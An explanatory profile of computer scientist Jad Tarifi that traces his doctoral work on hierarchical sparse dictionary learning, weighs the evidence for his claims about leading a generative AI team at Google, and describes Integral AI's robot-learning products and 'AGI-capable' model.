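# Jad Tarifi: From Doctoral Research and Google to Integral AI

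## Who is Jad Tarifi, and what did he research before Google?

Jad Tarifi is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who grew up in Lebanon, earned a doctorate at the University of Florida in 2012 and worked at Google from 2012 to 2021. In 2021 he co-founded Integral AI, which develops AI for robots and says it has built an "AGI-capable" model. His research began in theoretical computer science, with the idea that one simple procedure, repeated many times, might explain much of how the brain processes sensory data.

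Generative AI produces new text, images or other data resembling what it learned from. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of them are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The neocortex is the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, and Tarifi has used it as a model for AI since he was a student. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Tarifi instead defines it as the ability to learn unseen skills safely and with no more energy than a human needs.

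### Degrees and dates

In *Jad Tarifi, Integral AI CEO and former Google Research team lead*, an episode of the podcast AI and the Future of Work, Tarifi said that a childhood fascination with physics and mathematics led him to a master's degree in quantum computing. He enjoyed the subject but came to doubt that it would do much for society, since he thought a working quantum computer would change little about how people live. By then he was also taking courses in neuroscience and psychology, and he settled on a doctorate that would give the study of intelligence a mathematical foundation broad enough to cover machines and "maybe even alien intelligence".

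Other accounts of his education agree on Florida but differ on what came before it. The most detailed is Reval's *Jad Tarifi*, a recruiter's profile. me.sh's *Jad Tarifi* appears to be an automated digest of other web pages, and Qwoted's *Jad Tarifi* is a biography for journalists looking for sources. IRCN's *Jad Tarifi* is on the site of a neuroscience institute at the University of Tokyo that hosted him as a speaker. Profiles like these usually repeat what their subject supplies. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Meera Sitharam* page, part of a database of doctorates and advisers, is better evidence for his doctorate. The database relies on submissions and is no substitute for a university register, but the project has no stake in promoting him.

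| Date | Step | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Bachelor's in computer engineering, American University of Beirut | Reval; me.sh lists the university without a degree |
| No date | Study at the University of Waterloo, Canada | The host of AI and the Future of Work; me.sh; absent from Reval |
| 2006 | Summer internship at Amazon | Reval and me.sh |
| 2007 | Master's in quantum computing, University of Florida | Reval; IRCN and Qwoted give the subject but no university |
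| 2007–2008 | Analyst at Capital One, a bank | me.sh only |
| 2008–2010 | Part-time teaching at Florida, including an introduction to AI | Reval only |
| 2012 | Doctorate, University of Florida | Mathematics Genealogy Project and all the profiles that name a university |
| 2012–2021 | Google | Reval and me.sh |
| 2021 | Co-founds Integral AI | Reval, me.sh and AI and the Future of Work |
| 2026 | Preparing a second venture, Superintelligence Foundry | IRCN |

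The podcast's host introduced Tarifi as a Waterloo undergraduate, which is hard to reconcile with his 2004 bachelor's degree from Beirut, and no profile gives a Waterloo degree or date. He may have spent part of his undergraduate years there. Reval lists a Putnam award, which weakly supports this because the Putnam is a mathematics competition for undergraduates at American and Canadian universities.

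### One researcher, two first names

The papers from his Florida research are under the name Mohamad Tarifi, which is also the 2012 graduate's name in the genealogy database. None of the profiles of Jad Tarifi includes the name Mohamad, and the papers do not include the name Jad, so treating the two as one man is an inference.

It is a strong inference, though. The university and the year of the doctorate match. So does the employer, since a 2014 paper lists Mohamad Tarifi's affiliation as Google. Reval's subject tags for Jad Tarifi include dictionary learning and sparse representations, the two central topics of Mohamad Tarifi's papers. The phrasing is also similar. IRCN describes Jad Tarifi's dissertation as a study of "mathematically rigorous theories of intelligence inspired by the brain", and the abstract of Mohamad Tarifi's first paper on the subject gives its ultimate goal as "a mathematically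 rigorous, integrated theory of intelligence".

The genealogy database lists no title for Tarifi's dissertation, but it names his adviser, Meera Sitharam. She is a professor whose primary field is discrete and computational geometry, according to the University of Florida's *Meera Sitharam* page. She also works on the foundations of machine learning, and the two papers she wrote with Tarifi reflect both interests.

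### A building block borrowed from the cortex

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle observed that the neocortex consists of columns of cells, and that a column might serve as its basic computing unit. If every column runs roughly the same procedure, then anyone who wants to imitate the cortex can look for that one procedure and repeat it, with no need for separate programs for sight and hearing. Tarifi, Sitharam and Ho (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Sparse Representations using Iterative Dictionary Learning and Dimension Reduction*, proposed a candidate. (The paper dates from 2011. The copy in circulation has a 2018 date, but the newest work in its bibliography is from February 2011.)

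They built on work from the 1990s by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who had shown that a program that describes natural images with only a few features at a time learns features much like the patterns that cells in the early visual areas respond to. It remained unclear how to extend this to higher areas, where cells respond to whole shapes and objects. The 2011 paper presents its building block as progress on this problem.

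Its other inspiration is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. Roughly, Friston claims that a brain works to keep its sensory input unsurprising, either by predicting that input better or by acting to change it. Average surprise, or entropy, is hard to compute directly, so he proposes that the brain minimises a stand-in for it called free energy. Tarifi still reasoned this way years later on the podcast, where he said a toddler fears a hot stove because touching it produces a "very surprising and therefore unpleasant" state. A child with a good model of the world then generalises to other hot things after a single burn.

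The 2011 paper, however, does not use Friston's principle in its mathematics, and its algorithm has no free-energy term. The paper calls the project "intuitively inspired" by the principle and judges Friston's own hierarchical models, which run in continuous time, too difficult to turn into a practical computation. It also leaves feedback, attention and action, which make up most of Friston's theory, for later and treats only the upward flow of data from the senses.

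#### Step one: a dictionary

Suppose each data point x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness values in a small patch of an image. Dictionary learning looks for a set of n feature vectors, the columns of a matrix D, from which every data point can be built by combining only a few:

x = Dθ, with at most s nonzero entries in θ.

The vector θ is the point's code. It records which features make up the point and how much of each. Usually n is larger than d, so the code is longer than the data it describes, but almost all of its entries are zero.

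Finding the dictionary and the codes together is hard, and most methods alternate. They hold the dictionary fixed and look for a sparse code for each point, then hold the codes fixed and improve the dictionary, and go round again. For the codes, Tarifi and colleagues used basis pursuit, which minimises the total size of the entries in θ as a substitute for counting the nonzero ones. This shortcut comes with a guarantee only if the number of nonzero entries stays below

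1/2 + 1/(2C),

where C is the overlap between the two most similar features, 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. At C = 0.2 the formula permits two features per data point, and at C = 0.5 only one. The authors acknowledge this as a practical limitation, because a useful dictionary tends to contain features that resemble one another.

#### Step two: compression

The long code then has to shrink, or each layer of a hierarchy would hand the next one more numbers than it received. Multiplying θ by a matrix A with fewer rows than columns would normally destroy information. Sparse vectors are an exception. A matrix with the restricted isometry property barely changes the length of any vector that has at most s nonzero entries:

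(1 − δ) ≤ ‖Aθ‖² / ‖θ‖² ≤ (1 + δ), for some small δ.

The difference between two such codes has at most 2s nonzero entries. So if the property also holds for 2s, compression nearly preserves the distances between codes, and basis pursuit can recover the full code from the short one. The short code needs only s log n numbers, up to a constant factor. With 10,000 features and five nonzero entries per code, s log n is about 46. Suitable matrices are easy to make because random entries work with high probability.

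Under the formula, squaring the number of features lengthens the compressed code only as much as doubling s would, so enlarging the dictionary adds expressive power while lengthening the code less than raising s does. But a bigger dictionary also crowds more features into the same space, which raises C and makes basis pursuit unreliable, and the paper does not resolve this conflict.

#### A worked example

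Take data in the plane in which every point lies along one of three directions: (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1). The dictionary consists of those three vectors, and s = 1. The codes of the features themselves are

(1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1),

so two-dimensional data now has three-dimensional codes. Any two of these codes are √2 apart.

We can return to two dimensions by projecting the codes onto the plane perpendicular to (1,1,1), which means subtracting 1/3 from every entry. The first two codes become (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). Their difference is still (1, −1, 0), so the distance between them is still √2. The other two distances are also unchanged, because each difference was already perpendicular to (1,1,1) and the projection removes only the component along that direction. The three codes therefore form an equilateral triangle.

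It may look as if the unit has gone from two dimensions to three and back for nothing. But in the original plane (1,1) was closer to (1,0) and to (0,1) than those two were to each other, and in the output all three are equally far apart. The unit has replaced raw position with the identity of the feature. (The preservation is exact only for these three codes. Points with other coefficients move somewhat closer together: the codes (1,0,0) and (2,0,0) start at distance 1 and finish at about 0.82.)

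#### Stacking the units

To build a hierarchy, the algorithm cuts an image or a video into small blocks and arranges them as a tree. At the bottom, the two steps turn each block into a short code. The codes of neighbouring blocks, joined end to end, become the input to the unit above them, which learns its own dictionary of combinations of features. This repeats up to the top of the tree, where an ordinary classifier can use the result. For images, all blocks on one level share a dictionary. The designer has to supply the shape of the tree, since the paper has no method for learning it.

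The paper argues for this design by comparing it with two earlier models of the cortex. H-Max, by Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio, keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. This discards information, so its designer must decide in advance which differences do not matter, such as a shift to the left. Hierarchical Temporal Memory, which Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George developed, keeps the information, but its representations grow at every level. The compression step is meant to avoid both problems, and being able to run the unit backwards would help once someone added feedback. The paper also presents both older models as special cases of its own model, but it supports this with informal correspondences rather than a proof.

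### The tests

The experiments were small, and the paper describes them as preliminary. The researchers used the new units to extract features, then classified each image by a vote among its three nearest neighbours. They did not tune the settings.

The first dataset was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Method | Error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Supervised dictionary learning | 1.05% |
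| One layer of the new unit | 1.24% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Two layers of the new unit | 2.01% |
| Reconstructive dictionary learning | 4.33% |
| Nearest neighbours on raw images | 5.0% |

The second layer made the results worse, and the paper doesn't explain why, even though its title is about hierarchical representations. The other experiment used only one layer, so neither experiment provides evidence that stacking layers helps.

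The comparison itself may also be unfair. Tarifi and colleagues ran their model on "all pairs" of digits, which most naturally means that each test was a choice between two digits, such as 3 and 8. Guessing is right half the time in such a test, but only a tenth of the time when all ten digits are possible. They do not explain where the figures for the other methods came from, but 5.0% for nearest neighbours and 1.4% for a support vector machine are the error rates commonly quoted for the full ten-digit task. If the 1.24% is an average over pairs, it is not comparable with those figures. Each digit can be confused with nine others, so an average error of 1.24% per pair could mean a ten-way error of as much as 11% in the worst case. Tarifi and colleagues might instead have combined the pairwise decisions into a ten-way answer, which would make the comparison fair, but they report a standard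 deviation alongside each error rate, which fits an average over pairs better.

The second dataset was COIL-30, photographs of 30 objects from 72 angles each. The model trained on four labelled images per object, taken a quarter-turn apart. With one layer, it reached 87.8% accuracy, behind a method listed as VTU (89.9%) and ahead of a support vector machine (84.9%), a convolutional neural network (84.8%) and nearest neighbours (81.8%). That looks respectable for a test as demanding as learning from four examples, but this experiment also ran on pairs of classes, so the same doubt applies. The results support the modest conclusion that the features carry useful information about the images, but they don't establish that the method was competitive with the best of its day.

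### When does a dictionary exist?

The 2011 paper was meant to bring provable guarantees to theories of intelligence, but it proved little itself. A later paper, *An Incidence Geometry approach to Dictionary Learning* (2018), proved a theorem about the first of the 2011 paper's two steps. In it, Sitharam, Tarifi and Wang studied when a dictionary of a given size exists and when the data allows only finitely many such dictionaries. A short version had appeared at a Canadian computational geometry conference in 2014, when Tarifi was already at Google.

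The question mattered because, as Sitharam and colleagues point out, the usual alternating methods work well in practice but aren't guaranteed to find the true dictionary. Other researchers had proved guarantees only under stronger conditions, for instance that no two features are too similar. Sitharam and colleagues instead assumed that they already knew which features each data point uses, but not what those features are.

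This turns dictionary learning into a problem like one in engineering, where the question is whether a framework of bars and joints stands firm or can flex. The theorem comes down to counting. The length of a feature vector doesn't matter, only its direction, so each of the n features has d − 1 numbers left to choose. Each data point must lie in the span of its s features, and this imposes d − s constraints. With m data points, the constraints exactly use up the freedom when

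(d − s)m = (d − 1)n.

The theorem states that, for typical data, the points limit the dictionary to finitely many solutions, with no redundant constraints, if and only if two conditions hold. The totals must balance as above, and no subset of the features may have more constraints than free numbers. The paper illustrates this with four features in four dimensions and six data points, each built from two features. The points give 2 × 6 = 12 constraints and the features have 3 × 4 = 12 free numbers, so the totals balance. "Typical" excludes special arrangements of the points, and the solutions may involve complex numbers, so the theorem does not guarantee a usable dictionary.

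A corollary shows that if the m points are scattered uniformly at random over a sphere, any dictionary that represents them needs at least (d − s)/(d − 1) × m features. For 9,000 random points in ten dimensions, with three features per point, that means at least 7,000 features. With one feature per point, the formula gives one feature for every data point, as it should. Sitharam and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that reaches the bound, though a dictionary nearly as large as the data does little to summarize it.

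So a sparse representation saves space only when the world that produced the data is built from a limited set of recurring parts. Tarifi made the same point informally on the podcast when he described the design of an AI system as a set of assumptions about the world. His assumptions were that things break down into modules, more or less hierarchically, and that only a few of the things that could happen are happening at any one time.

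## What did he do at Google, and how much of it can be confirmed?

Tarifi took these ideas to Google in 2012 and stayed until 2021. On AI and the Future of Work, he said the company gave him the support to "bring them to life". There is good evidence that he worked there as a researcher. His best-known claim about those years, that he founded Google's first generative AI team, rests on his own word and on biographies that seem to derive from it.

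### Roles and dates

Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Researcher Seeks to Transform Japan's Robots With AI* (2026) calls Tarifi and his co-founder, Nima Asgharbeygi, former Google researchers. The other solid evidence is the Google affiliation on the 2014 paper by Sitharam and colleagues. They credited their funding to the US National Science Foundation and the software company SolidWorks, so the paper continues his Florida research and doesn't show what he did at Google.

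Reval, the recruiter's profile, lists his job titles as research software engineer, tech lead and manager in a single entry from January 2012 to January 2021, with no dates for the promotions. The title of an Unpacking Japan podcast episode, *Why this Google tech lead left to start an AI company*, also uses "tech lead", which at Google usually means an engineer who directs a team's technical work. Tarifi said on AI and the Future of Work that he had "a leadership role from the beginning", which is possible if he led a small project while still an engineer. According to me.sh, he led teams in both Google AI and Google Research, but these were largely one organisation, since Google renamed its research division Google AI in 2018.

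He first went to Tokyo in 2020 for a Google project, according to *Techie quits Google after 10 years to pursue AI career in Japan* (Acharya, 2025). If Reval's end date is right, he left Google within about a year.

### The "imagination models"

Tarifi said on *AI and the Future of Work* that the team he started "built the first generative AI model at Google", and that it worked on images and short videos. He described generation as a stand-in for the deeper goal of understanding. A program that can produce a plausible next second of video must have learned something about how objects move, and researchers can use the quality of its output to measure how much.

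Qwoted calls the results "imagination models" and says he also led research on learning from limited data. The two subjects are related because a model that has already learned from unlabelled pictures what pictures look like needs fewer labelled ones to tell a 3 from an 8. Diederik Kingma and colleagues, at the University of Amsterdam and Google DeepMind, showed this in 2014 with a generative model that reached an error of about 3.3% on the MNIST digits using labels on only 100 images. Tarifi's test in Florida with four photographs per object was an earlier attempt at the same kind of problem.

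### What could such a team have built in 2013?

A generative model estimates how probable different data points are, so that one can draw new ones from it. Tarifi's doctoral work was already close to this. One could choose a few features at random, give each a weight, and compute Dθ to get a new data point. It would probably look like noise, because real images don't combine their features independently.

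In 2013 the best-known neural networks for generating images were Boltzmann machines and their relatives. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had used a stack of them to generate handwritten digits in 2006. These networks were awkward to train and sample from because both steps relied on long chains of random updates. Two inventions soon made both much easier.

Kingma and Max Welling published the variational autoencoder in December 2013. An encoder network turns an image x into a range of likely short codes z, written q(z|x), and a decoder network turns a code back into an image. Training maximises

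E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The expression on the left rewards accurate reconstruction. KL measures how far the codes stray from p(z), usually a simple bell curve. Because training keeps the codes near that curve, one can draw a random z from it and decode it into an image that was never in the data. (With its sign reversed, this objective is a form of the free energy in Friston's theory, which had inspired Tarifi's 2011 paper.)

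Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in Montreal followed in June 2014 with the generative adversarial network. A generator G turns random noise into images while a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. They train against each other:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

In theory the contest ends when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and D can do no better than output 1/2 every time, but in practice training was unstable, and the early images were small and blurry.

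So a team that started in 2013 would have started before either method was widely known. Given Tarifi's training, it could plausibly have used Boltzmann machines, older kinds of autoencoder or a sparse hierarchy like the one from Florida, then switched when a better method appeared.

It is harder to confirm that Tarifi's generative AI team was Google's first. By 2007 Google's machine translation already used models that estimate the next word from the previous few. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, by Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google, describes versions trained on up to two trillion words. Such models are generative in the technical sense because one can sample text from them, so Tarifi's claim has to be about images and video, or about neural networks. The start date also matters because Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the same month in which three DeepMind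 researchers, Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, published their own version of the variational autoencoder. Tarifi's team could have preceded them if it started in 2013, but not if it started in 2015.

### Google's first, or the world's?

Tarifi himself spoke of "the first generative AI team at Google" in an interview with Romero (2025), *How AI startups can compete with the AI giants*, though he also called himself "one of the founders of generative AI". Acronym's *Q&A*, a newsletter interview, also describes the team as Google's first. *Former Google AI Researcher Spins off AI Robotics Startup in Tokyo*, an item from the news aggregator SentiSense, and a company profile on NeuronFeed both give the year 2013. IRCN's biography of him makes the broadest claim, that the team was the "world's first" in generative AI.

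The claim that Tarifi led "the world's first" generative AI team is wrong on any ordinary reading, since Hinton's group was generating images years before he joined Google. The wording may be a copying error. The biography on an event page for his book, Freedom Series Tour's *A Vision for Humanity's Future*, says that at Google AI he led "its first Generative AI team" and "spearheaded research on learning from limited data". Qwoted has the same words about limited data but no "first". IRCN has much the same biography as the event page, but with "the world's first" instead of "its first" and AI inspired by the cerebral cortex instead of limited data. The event page gives an address at Integral AI for enquiries, so all three biographies probably derive from one text from his office, and their agreement doesn't independently confirm his account.

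Romero, the head of Google for Startups Japan, is a slightly better witness. He introduced Tarifi as the founder of Google's first generative AI team, and someone in his job might have heard if that claim were absurd. But he works with start-ups, not on the history of Google's research, and he doesn't mention checking the claim.

Publications would be much better evidence. *Mohamad Tarifi*, a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists preprint and published versions of three papers, dated between 2011 and 2018. He wrote all three with Sitharam, on sparse representations or dictionary learning. *Jad Tarifi*, a similar page on csauthors.net, lists four papers, the earliest from 2024. Neither page lists any work on generative models from his years at Google.

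This counts against the claim, but not heavily. Many Google engineers build things without publishing them, and neither bibliography covers patents or internal prototypes. But Google researchers were publishing freely on image generation at the time, and a team that had built the company's first image generator would have had an obvious subject for a paper.

The earliest dated public trace of his interest in generative AI at Google is his discussion of the subject at the Transformative Technology Conference, which Qwoted links to and dates "as early as in 2016." Google engineers had already released DeepDream, which fills photographs with dreamlike patterns, in 2015. In a 2016 talk transcribed on Amara, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that his group's work on machine perception had "unexpectedly connected with the world of machine creativity" over the past year. This doesn't rule out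 an earlier team elsewhere in a company that large, but it isn't evidence for one either.

Tarifi probably led a small team that worked on generating images, and it may have been among the first at Google to do so. A paper, an internal document or a named colleague could settle the rest. Asgharbeygi might be able to vouch for it, but as co-founder he has the same interest in the story as Tarifi does.

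### Did his teams help to create the transformer?

The written introduction to AI and the Future of Work goes further, saying that Tarifi spent nine years building teams whose technologies "led to innovations like the transformer architecture behind ChatGPT". It doesn't name the technologies.

Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need*: Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer, Niki Parmar, Jakob Uszkoreit, Llion Jones, Aidan Gomez, Łukasz Kaiser and Illia Polosukhin. A footnote divides up the credit. Uszkoreit proposed replacing the older recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, with self-attention. Vaswani and Polosukhin designed and built the first models, and Shazeer proposed the formula at their centre:

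softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

Each word has a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V), and d is the length of a key. The formula compares every query with every key, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. This gives each word information from the rest of the sentence.

Tarifi is not among the authors. The acknowledgements name two other researchers, and the reference list has nothing by him. The design grew out of work on translating text, whereas he says his team began with images and short videos. Some influence through conversations inside Google is possible, but there is no evidence of it.

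On the podcast, Tarifi credited Google Research as a whole with the transformer and "many, many other breakthroughs", and said he was fortunate to be there. He did not claim the transformer as his own invention. The second-hand accounts closest to his own are also modest about his role. TelecomLive's *Man goes to Japan for Google project, leaves 10-year-old job to…*, which summarises an essay he gave to Business Insider in 2025, says he "witnessed" the rise of transformers.

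Tarifi does seem to have worked with transformers. When Romero suggested that he had led teams for about nine years while working with them, Tarifi did not object, and called transformers one of the "very exciting, scalable architectures" for models that imagine new things. He can't have worked with them for all nine years, because the design was less than four years old when he left Google. Many researchers there were using transformers by then, and having used them is a much smaller claim than the one in the podcast's introduction.

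### Why he left

Tarifi told Romero that transformers had a bottleneck "in terms of reliability and in terms of efficiency". He was blunter on AI and the Future of Work, praising the engineering but calling the architectures "very poorly designed". He thinks transformers have too few built-in assumptions about the world, since they simply attend to everything that came before. In his view, language is forgiving enough for this to work, given enough money for data and computing, but it breaks down when a system must combine several kinds of data, such as vision, sound and movement.

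Part of the problem is that the formula above requires a million comparisons for 1,000 words and 100 million for 10,000 words. Video splits into far more pieces than that.

He also said that a person learns from perhaps 15 years of video, while YouTube has about 15,000 years of it. The real gap is wider, because at the 500 hours a minute that YouTube has reported, its users upload some 30,000 years of video every year. But the comparison makes the brain seem more efficient at learning than it is, because the 15 years leave out the expectations that humans start with, which Tarifi said in the same interview were learned "across evolutionary history".

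He also complained that large models use all their parameters all the time, when they should activate only a few. Google was already working on this. In January 2017, Shazeer and colleagues published a network that sends each word through only a few of its many parts. In January 2021, the month Tarifi left according to Reval, Google researchers presented a 1.6-trillion-parameter transformer built on the same idea.

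He told Romero that he could have pursued his own approach at Google, so the technical limits alone don't explain why he had to leave. The deciding factor was the uses he had in mind, such as robotics and real-time user interfaces, which he said had "nothing to do with search". On AI and the Future of Work, he added automated science. He also said there that he had been against founding a start-up, because at Google he didn't have to deal with fundraising or personnel problems, but he decided that the extra speed was worth it. According to TelecomLive's summary of the Business Insider essay, his vision no longer fitted Google's advertising-driven priorities. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about 80% of its revenue from advertising in 2020.

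He was angrier when speaking to Acronym, complaining of "organizational inertia" and saying Google cared less about its professed ideals than about "political power play". He thought things had been somewhat better under Larry Page and had got worse since. Page handed over as Google's chief executive in 2015, and Tarifi stayed for more than five years after that. Google's current family of models, Gemini, came out after he left. He called it "completely incompetent", which is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's view, in *Noam Shazeer is back at Google, and this time he's aiming for AGI*, that Gemini is at the front of the field.

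Acronym also reports, not quite accurately, that robotics was outside Google's scope at the time. Google bought several robotics companies in 2013, including Boston Dynamics and Schaft, a University of Tokyo spin-off. It then sold Boston Dynamics and closed Schaft, but its researchers kept publishing on robot learning. When Tarifi left in 2021, Alphabet was still running Everyday Robots, a project to build machines that could learn ordinary chores.

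## What has Integral AI built, and what is his role now?

Integral AI, which Tarifi founded with Nima Asgharbeygi, works with Japanese manufacturers on teaching robots new skills. It has announced two products, Stream and Genesis, and in December 2025 announced what it calls an "AGI-capable" model. Bloomberg has reported on the robot work, but nearly everything known about the model comes from the company.

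### The company and its co-founder

Before he joined Google, Asgharbeygi had probably worked on programs that learn games by trial and error, since the name is rare and it appears on a paper in the right field. Asgharbeygi, Stracuzzi and Langley (2006), in *Relational Temporal Difference Learning*, started from a standard method in which a program corrects its estimate of how good a position is by looking at the position that follows:

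V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the estimated value of position s, r is any reward on the way to the next position s′, α sets the size of the correction, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. A program that keeps a separate value for every position learns nothing about positions it has never reached. Asgharbeygi and colleagues described positions by the relations between objects in them, so what the program learned from one position also applied to others with the same relations. In two test games, their program learned faster than methods that didn't use relations.

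Accounts differ on where Integral AI is based. Bloomberg calls it "Silicon Valley-born", and Preqin's *Integral AI, Inc*, an investment database profile, lists its headquarters in San Francisco. The company announced Genesis from Menlo Park, in Silicon Valley, in February 2025 and its AGI-capable model from Tokyo that December. Romero, who interviewed Tarifi in Tokyo, described it as a San Francisco company with engineering teams in Japan, and Tarifi did not correct him. Tarifi now lives in Japan. The simplest reading is that Integral AI is an American company with a base in the San Francisco area, and that Tarifi runs it and much of its engineering from Tokyo.

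In March 2026, Integral AI had 15 staff, had raised about $5.5 million and was looking for about $10 million more, according to The Star's *Former Google AI researcher sets up AI robotics startup in Tokyo* (2026), which reprints the Bloomberg report in full. Entrepreneur Loop's *Robotics Startup Integral AI Is Betting Japan Will Outpace Silicon Valley* lists SoftBank's Deepcore, Samsung Next and IT-Farm as investors, but it gives no source for the names and mostly reworks Bloomberg's report.

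Spread over five years and 15 people, $5.5 million is about $73,000 per person a year, before any spending on computers. The team was presumably smaller at first, and clients may have paid for some of the work. Even so, the company can't have trained anything on the scale of a leading language model. Tarifi told Bloomberg that $10 million was enough to develop an algorithm and that the company would seek greater scale after launching Genesis.

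### Partners, and the case for Japan

The best-supported partnership is with the car parts maker Denso. Since 2021 Integral AI has helped Denso teach industrial robots new skills by having them observe demonstrations. Speaking to Romero, Tarifi named Denso Wave, Denso's robot-making subsidiary, and mentioned a collaboration with Honda. The known work for Honda is a demonstration for its research arm, Honda R&D. In March 2026, however, The Star reported that Integral AI was holding "initial discussions" with Honda, Toyota, Nissan, Sony and Mitsui Chemicals, so the demonstration had apparently not led to regular work in Honda's factories.

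Tarifi's argument for Japan starts with its robot industry. He told Romero that Japan makes about half of the world's industrial robots, but Bloomberg cites an International Federation of Robotics estimate of 29%. The federation's figure was 45% in 2022, which is close to Tarifi's. He thinks Japan is weaker in AI and computing, and he wanted to combine its robots with Silicon Valley's software.

He also thinks other start-ups overlook Japan's young engineers because of the language barrier. Integral AI hires junior engineers and helps them adjust to working in English, which takes three to six months. He said the company doesn't need many senior AI researchers because "we are not a research lab" and it already knows what to build. Engineers in the San Francisco area are more expensive and tend to leave soon after their training. This is a sensible way to staff a company that has already solved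 its main scientific problems. But Tarifi also says the company has made breakthroughs on problems that much larger laboratories are still working on, which is harder to believe of a team of mostly junior engineers without published results.

He gave Romero four reasons why most robotics start-ups fail. One company makes the robot arm and another installs it, so nobody controls the whole product or can improve it quickly. A factory can hire a worker for $10,000 a year, which is less than the cost of the metal in the robot. Sales are also slow. One large Japanese company told him that production at a planned factory would begin in 2032. And each new task has needed its own engineering team. A robot that could learn any task would remove the need for those teams, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of materials or the wait for new factories to open.

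### How the technology is supposed to work

The design still resembles the hierarchy of sparse codes from Tarifi's student days. As he explained to Romero, each layer forms abstractions from its input, and the layer above forms abstractions of those abstractions. For example, a low layer might pick out edges, a higher one cups, and a still higher one the concept "container", which includes both cups and buckets. Tarifi says the design needs less data and computing than a transformer, though it can use transformers as building blocks.

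On top of this is a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system acts. Tarifi calls it an "inner theater" in which the system can try out actions before taking them. At Google he treated video prediction as a good test of understanding, but he now thinks it falls short. The notes to *What Comes After AGI?*, his second appearance on the podcast AI and the Future of Work, include a discussion of why video prediction alone can't support reliable reasoning.

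A system with a world model can plan by predicting the results of several courses of action and choosing the one with the best result. Tarifi told Romero that the plans can then serve as training data. A chess beginner has to think about every move, but with practice good moves come to mind at once, which frees the player to plan further ahead. DeepMind showed in 2017 that a program can improve this way, when AlphaGo Zero learned Go by training its neural network to match the results of its own search.

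Go suits this method unusually well because the program has the exact rules and gets a definite result from every game. A robot has to learn how things in a kitchen behave, and small errors add up. If a world model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it predicts all 100 steps of a plan correctly only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Higher layers could help by making plans shorter, since "fetch the milk" is one step at a high level and hundreds of movements at a low one. Showing that Integral AI's hierarchy delivers this benefit would take measurements on long tasks.

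The system is also meant to gather its own data. In Tarifi's example, a model inventing a drug would combine molecules, observe the results, update its theory and design the next experiment. He calls this active learning and considers it "the key to achieving AGI". In January 2025 he said the company had simple versions and would release a much more general one within weeks.

Tarifi also told Romero that a robot can learn much of what it needs by watching others. He said a model that understands the world then needs only a little practice with a new body, which he compared to stretching before going to the gym. He expects practice on ten kinds of robot to make the eleventh easier.

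#### Learning without forgetting

Tarifi also claims to have solved catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. It happens because different skills share the same adjustable numbers, or weights. Take a tiny model that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Suppose the model has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), using the weights (1, 1), and must now learn to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Training on the new example alone changes only w₁, which rises to 3. This makes the new output correct but changes the old one from 2 to 4. Training on both examples together would have led to the weights (3, −1), which give the correct output for each.

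Researchers have long used such practice, known as replay, and in 2017 a DeepMind team published a method that holds in place the weights that matter most to old skills. These methods reduce forgetting, but they usually require more memory or reduce the ability to learn. Tarifi told Romero that his company had solved the problem "in a clever way" but did not explain how. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov, who interviewed Tarifi about the December announcement, comes closest to an explanation. In *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, Danaylov (2025) says the system is "dreaming" to consolidate its memories, which sounds like a form of replay.

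Tarifi concedes that competitors can eventually copy any architecture, including his. He hopes to stay ahead with a model that keeps learning from its users, because a rival starting from scratch would lack what that model had learned. The plan doesn't work without a solution to forgetting. The claim about forgetting would be fairly easy to test by teaching a model twenty skills in a row and then measuring how well it still performs the first.

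### Stream and Genesis

Little information is available about Stream. The notes to Romero's interview, first published on January 6, 2025, link to a "Stream product announcement" but don't describe the product. Preqin mentions an interface that works across several devices and kinds of data, which may be Stream. Tarifi had given real-time user interfaces as one of his reasons for leaving Google, so such a product would fit.

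*Integral AI Unveils Genesis* (2025), a company announcement on the trade site Automation.com, describes Genesis as a platform for creating and managing "universal operators", AI workers that can use both software and machines. The operators rely on "universal simulators", the company's name for its world models. A user would state a goal, such as arranging deliveries or running a factory, and an operator would plan the steps and carry them out with the available tools. Operators would also design new robots and have existing arms and 3D printers build them.

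The announcement lists skills that the platform had "already mastered", including pouring liquids, scooping powder, handling wires and assembling parts. Liquids, powders and wires are hard for robots to handle because they change shape as they move. The announcement includes no success rates and no information on how many demonstrations each skill took or whether a robot could still pour with an unfamiliar jug. The Honda R&D demonstration focused on planning and used techniques that Integral AI compared to those in AlphaGo and OpenAI's o1 models. Integral AI published no scores for that demonstration either.

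Genesis opened to selected developers in a private trial, with a public launch due in 2025. By March 2026, the launch had moved to later that year. Tarifi told Bloomberg at the time that the next step was for a robot to teach itself to carry out a request such as "make a coffee", so the company evidently did not yet have a robot that could do this reliably.

### What Tarifi means by AGI

Tarifi explained to Romero that the safety and energy conditions in his definition of AGI each rule out a form of cheating. A company can give a system almost any particular skill by training it on enough examples, but this wastes energy. A robot could find the right movement by trying every possible one, but it might damage the room before finding it.

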